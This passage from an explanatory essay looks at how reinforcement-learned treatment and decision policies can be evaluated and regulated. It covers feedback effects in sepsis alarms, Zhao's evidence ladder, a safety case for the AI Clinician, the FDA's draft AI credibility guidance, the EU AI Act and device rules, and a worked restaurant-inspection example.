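Faults can also arise outside the treatment rule. In 2024, a phone app for the insulin pump that runs Control-IQ kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The FDA listed 224 injuries in its recall notice. The trial of Control-IQ could not have revealed this fault, because the faulty version of the app was released years later.

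Wrong advice is harder to detect than a hardware fault such as a flat battery, partly because using the software changes the data people judge it by. Suppose 100 patients in a hospital would develop sepsis each month without early treatment. An alarm flags 80 of them, along with 400 other patients. Doctors respond quickly, and half of the 80 recover before they meet the definition of sepsis.

| | If nobody responds to the alarm | If doctors respond |
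|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 100 | 60 |
| Cases the alarm caught | 80 (80%) | 40 (67%) |
| Share of flags that look correct | 80 of 480 (17%) | 40 of 480 (8%) |

The alarm has prevented 40 cases of sepsis, but it seems to have become less accurate. If the company retrained the model on these records, it would be trained to treat those 40 patients as false alarms. The alarm can also seem more accurate than it is. If doctors test for sepsis mainly in patients it flags, they will miss cases among the others, and the alarm will appear to catch nearly every case. Bayesian Health's plan for monitoring its device relies on the same measures of accuracy, so the company will have to work out which changes come from the software and which from doctors' responses to it.

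Dosing software also raises a coverage problem. If doctors accept 98% of its recommendations, 10,000 decisions yield only 200 cases in which patients received something else, and the doctors had reasons for each of those. As a hospital comes to trust the software more, its records provide less evidence about whether another dose would have been better.

Randomisation solves both problems. A hospital could randomly hide one in 20 sepsis alerts from its staff and compare the outcomes of those patients with the outcomes of patients whose alerts were shown. A few patients would go without a warning that might have helped them, which is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts save lives. For dosing software, randomising between neighbouring doses, as described earlier, would restore the missing coverage.

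## Proposals for certifying policies trained on past decisions

The FDA and the EU judge treatment software under general product laws, and neither has a procedure designed for policies learned from past decisions. Several proposals could help fill that gap. They differ mainly in what a developer would have to show.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sorts the evidence for a policy into six rungs.

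| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem given to the computer match the real decision? | Clinicians and others affected review the inputs, the treatments and the reward |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks on coverage, confounding, missing data and timing |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to beat current practice? | Several off-policy estimates, with intervals and simple rules for comparison |
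| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, other reward weights, hidden confounding |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when people use it? | Shadow mode, then randomised or gradual introduction |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, with triggers for retesting or withdrawal |

Zhao wants every study to publish an evidence card showing the highest stage the policy has reached. For the AI Clinician and OVISS, that would be external validation, a test on records from other hospitals. The card would also list the effective sample size, the share of decisions without reliable coverage, and the policies that developers rejected. Listing the rejected policies would help readers allow for the winner's curse.

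The card has no pass mark, and Zhao says it is not a regulatory certification. A developer could honestly report an effective sample size of 1.9 and still claim to have carried out the estimation step. A regulator using the ladder would have to decide how much evidence is enough at each rung. Zhao suggests only that more evidence should be required when a policy's actions are more immediate and harder to reverse.

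Zhao also holds that higher rungs depend on lower ones, which is only partly true. A good randomised trial of a complete policy shows whether it works, even if the records used to train it were very poor. The retrospective rungs mostly help developers decide which policies to test in a trial. A trial does depend on sound formulation, because a trial that measures the wrong outcome can succeed while patients do worse.

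### Part of a safety case for the AI Clinician

Operators in industries such as rail and nuclear power often have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Festor and colleagues assembled part of a safety case for the AI Clinician. They used a method called AMLAS, which traces each bedside danger to a requirement on the model. With expert advice, they defined four hazards and counted how often doctors had encountered them at 984,269 decision points in the Boston records.

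| Hazardous decision | Times a patient was at risk | Share in which doctors took the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid at very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose at high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and the pressure in the central veins are both low | 661 | 53.8% |
| Highest fluid dose at normal blood pressure, with signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

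Doctors made at least one hazardous decision at 21,489 decision points, and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained model recommended one at 18,929 decision points, 12% fewer than the doctors but only 6% fewer than the original model.

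The reduction was small because a penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. If survival and death still scored +100 and −100, as in the original model, 30 points equal 15 percentage points of survival. The retrained model would still recommend a hazardous dose whenever it predicted a larger gain, and its predictions are least reliable for doses that doctors rarely gave. For this reason, Zhao warns against coding firm clinical exclusions only as penalties. A filter that blocked the four decisions would have reduced the count to zero, but it would need an override because some patients, such as those with certain brain haemorrhages, need unusually high blood pressure.

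Festor and colleagues reported that the penalties reduced performance only slightly. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. On the same assumption about scoring, 99.5 means that almost every patient would survive, and 0 means that half of the doctors' patients died. Neither is believable for these patients, so the estimates cannot show how much the extra safety reduced performance.

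The hazard counts are more reliable because anyone can check whether a policy recommends a listed action in a recorded situation, without estimating what would have happened to the patient. But the recorded situations arose under doctors' care, and following the policy would lead patients into different ones. The hazard labels are also debatable. Doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and some patients may have been receiving end-of-life care, so some of those decisions were probably right. Festor and colleagues did not examine whether patients fared worse after them.

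A policy could avoid all four hazards and still do worse than doctors. The list also omits known dangers, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. This kind of safety case can therefore justify rejecting or restricting a policy, but it cannot show that the policy helps.

### The FDA's test of credibility

Drug companies increasingly use AI to produce evidence for regulators. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In a draft guidance, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the agency proposes seven steps for deciding whether to trust such a model:

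1. State the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

Model risk combines the model's influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so staff have kept every trial participant in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high. In the other example, a model is used to check how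 full vials of a drug are. A mistake would again be serious, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which reduces the model's influence and makes the model risk medium.

The first example is a small treatment policy that past data can only partly evaluate. Staff watched everyone in earlier trials, so the data show how often supposedly low-risk participants had the reaction. If none of 300 did, the true rate is probably below 1%. But nobody in those trials had the reaction at home, so the data cannot show how many participants would survive it there.

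The FDA's draft guidance asks companies to compare a model's predictions with observed data not used to develop it, but if a policy recommends doses different from those patients received, these data would also lack outcomes for the recommended doses. The draft is more useful on two other points. It says that where a person makes the final decision, the company should evaluate the person and the model together, as Sivaraman and colleagues did with sepsis treatment advice. It also says that if the evidence is too weak, the company can add other evidence to reduce reliance on the model, test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use.

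The guidance covers AI that produces evidence about drugs, not treatment software sold as a product. It remains a draft, with no final version in the FDA's *newly added guidance documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026. In June the agency finalised international guidance on model-informed drug development, which covers the kind of modelling behind pembrolizumab's six-week schedule. In January the FDA (2026) and the EMA published ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of Makary and the agency's chief AI officer had left the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

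### Two sets of rules in Europe

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers software that recommends treatment and requires clinical evidence that the software's benefits outweigh its risks. A notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority designates to assess products, must review the software before it is sold. The strictest class includes software whose advice could lead to death or irreversible harm, such as advice on sepsis dosing.

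The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include medical AI that needs a notified body's review. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, these duties will take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports the final vote for the postponement, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved it later in June.

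One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer who follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that a system complies with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

Medical software may also leave the Act's main regime before the Act's duties begin. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, says the political deal behind the amendments includes removing double regulation, and Parliament announced an end to overlapping rules for machinery. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules, which would remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements too. Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal and added changes,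 according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls this year's changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay matters less for a treatment policy learned from records, because the Act mostly governs how developers build and supervise a system. It does not require a trial comparing patients treated with and without the system, so any pressure to run one would have to come from the device rules.

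### The case for drug-style approval of other AI

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether approval regulation could work for the most advanced AI models. By approval regulation they mean a government licence that depends on experiments the developer has to carry out. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, drew its own *Lessons from the FDA for AI* the same year. The case for approval that emerges from this debate has five premises:

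1. Developers know far more about their systems than buyers do, and buyers often cannot tell from experience whether a system works.
2. Some harms are too serious or too hard to reverse for lawsuits afterwards to be enough.
3. Tests before release can separate systems that work from systems that don't.
4. Developers will not run and disclose good tests unless they need the results to enter the market.
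5. A regulator can judge the tests and will refuse weak applications.

Medical experience supports the first and fourth premises. Hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when outside researchers exposed its weaknesses. AI Now emphasizes the fourth premise, arguing that one of the FDA's main achievements is making companies produce knowledge they would otherwise have little reason to gather, including whether a product works at all.

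Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful, mainly because of the third and fifth premises. With advanced general models, the product is hard to define, nobody can list all the possible harms or estimate their probabilities, and harms can spread far beyond the user. Responsibility is also divided among those who build, adapt and deploy a model. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit such models poorly, though better testing could make it more suitable.

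Later critics object to licensing itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that licences to build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile. Raposo criticises the AI Act on more commercial grounds, because heavy requirements can keep useful products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection hardly applies to a licence to use one policy for one purpose, because anyone could still build models. The cost of testing is a better objection, and a reason to use small, cheap trials where a mistake would do little damage.

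### Five ways in which a policy differs from a drug

A developer may retrain a model every month, while a drug's molecule stays the same for decades. But drug companies also change their manufacturing, and they must show that the product still performs as before. In its draft on AI credibility, the FDA likewise expects companies to repeat parts of their testing when a change affects performance. A regulator can approve a frozen version of a policy and treat retraining as a new version, with change control plans for minor updates. This approach works unless the policy updates itself continuously.

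The context of use is harder to define for general systems. A chatbot can answer questions about tax, chest pain and divorce, and no trial could cover all its uses. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering a competency-based approach to medical devices that use generative AI, which might resemble the way examiners test a trainee doctor on a range of skills. A policy trained on one kind of past decision has a much clearer use, although its owner may extend it. A benefits agency could buy a score for scheduling reviews of claims and later use it to stop payments, much as doctors prescribe drugs off-label. Approval would have to restrict what the agency does with the score as well as how the developer describes it.

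Approval trials also miss rare and slow harms. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial with 3,000 treated people will include no cases among them. Medicine handles the same problem with monitoring and withdrawals, which is a reason to keep approval and add those powers to it. These powers work only if someone looks for the harm. Dutch tax officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model. This went on for years before the government resigned over it in January 2021.

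Unlike tumours, people can learn how a policy works and change their behaviour in response. A claimant who learns that the model flags frequent changes of address may stop reporting them. The nearest medical parallel is perhaps antibiotic resistance, which also makes an old trial a poor guide to present benefit. An approval based on a six-month trial should therefore expire unless new evidence supports it.

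A final objection to drug-style approval is that some AI systems cannot be tested in anything like a controlled trial. Nobody can randomise which countries have a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. But officials who decide thousands of similar cases can often randomise among them, and more easily than doctors can, because most of the decisions are less urgent. Drug-style approval is therefore unworkable for some of the gravest risks of general AI but feasible for many ordinary public decisions.

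### Restaurant inspections on the evidence ladder

Suppose a city has 10,000 restaurants and can inspect 1,500 a year. It trains a policy on past inspections to choose which restaurants to visit.

At the formulation rung, the city has to say what inspections are for. The easiest reward to compute is the number of violations found. Suppose 100 visits to market stalls find 40 violations, of which the owners correct 5, while 100 visits to care-home kitchens find 10 and the staff correct them all. That reward favours the stalls, even though the care-home visits lead to twice as many corrections. The policy can pass this rung if the city rewards corrected violations and records whether owners correct them.

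Identification is harder because inspectors have reasons for their choices. In this invented city, they rotate through the restaurants with many complaints and visit others only after a tip-off, and nobody records the tip-offs.

| | Many complaints | Few complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Inspected last year | 1,000 | 500 |
| With serious violations, among those inspected | 150 (15%) | 150 (30%) |
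| With serious violations, among all | 15% | 5% |

A model trained on these records would rate restaurants with few complaints as twice as risky as the others, when they are only a third as risky. If the city moved its 1,000 rotating visits to those restaurants, the model would predict 300 violations. Without tip-offs, inspectors would find about 50, compared with 150 under the old rotation. Tip-offs confound these records, as severity of illness did in the invented hospital.

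The policy cannot move past this stage until the city collects better data. The city could start recording tip-offs, or choose some restaurants to inspect by lottery. If it randomly selected 150 restaurants with few complaints and found violations in eight, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 10%, which excludes the misleading 30% figure.

The policy could probably pass the estimation rung with lottery data. Choosing restaurants once a year is a single decision, so the weights do not multiply as they do over dozens of hourly doses. But analysts would have to value the schedule as a whole, because each visit uses time that inspectors could have spent elsewhere.

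Stress testing would expose a gap in a policy that relies on complaints. People in some districts may complain less because they distrust the city or do not speak its main language. The policy would send fewer inspectors there, they would find fewer violations, and after retraining the policy would send even fewer. Zhao describes the same feedback in healthcare, where giving a group fewer resources can seem to justify giving it even fewer. A lottery of 150 visits across ten districts would provide only 15 per district, far too few to show where the policy fails.

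The city could run a prospective study by randomly dividing its restaurants into two halves, using the policy to select visits in one and having experienced staff select them in the other. Inspectors should not know which method selected a restaurant, because they might search harder at some than at others. The trial's length depends heavily on the outcome measured. The table shows how long it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting each difference.

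| Outcome | Difference to detect | Size of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that find a serious violation | 20% or 30% | About 290 visits |
| Restaurants in violation afterwards, checked at random | 7% or 5% | About 2,200 visits |
| Restaurants with a food-poisoning outbreak in a year | 1% or 0.8% | About 35,000 restaurants |

The city could answer the first question in under five months. The second would take nearly three years of its inspection capacity, and the third would require seven times as many restaurants as the city has. A regulator might reasonably accept the second outcome if several cities ran the trial together. Answering the first question would show only that the policy finds violations, not that restaurants become safer.

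After approval, restaurant owners would learn what prompts an inspection. Continuing to inspect a small number of restaurants chosen by lottery each year would let the city see whether violations were rising among those the policy didn't select, and withdraw the policy if they were.

A policy that decides who receives a benefit would stall earlier than one for restaurant inspections. Past decisions record whom officials refused, but not whether those people were entitled to the benefit, unless they appealed. A policy trained to match these decisions would score well by repeating the officials' mistakes. To get sound training data, the city would first need a panel to re-examine a random sample of old cases. The AI Act also lists benefit decisions, but not restaurant inspections, as a sensitive use, so the duties for high-risk AI will apply to these systems from December 2027.

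A trial that refused eligible people a benefit at random would be unethical and usually illegal, but a lottery can be a fair way to share a benefit when there is not enough for everyone who qualifies. In 2008 Oregon drew names from a waiting list for a limited number of places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and researchers used the draw to measure how the insurance affected those who won.
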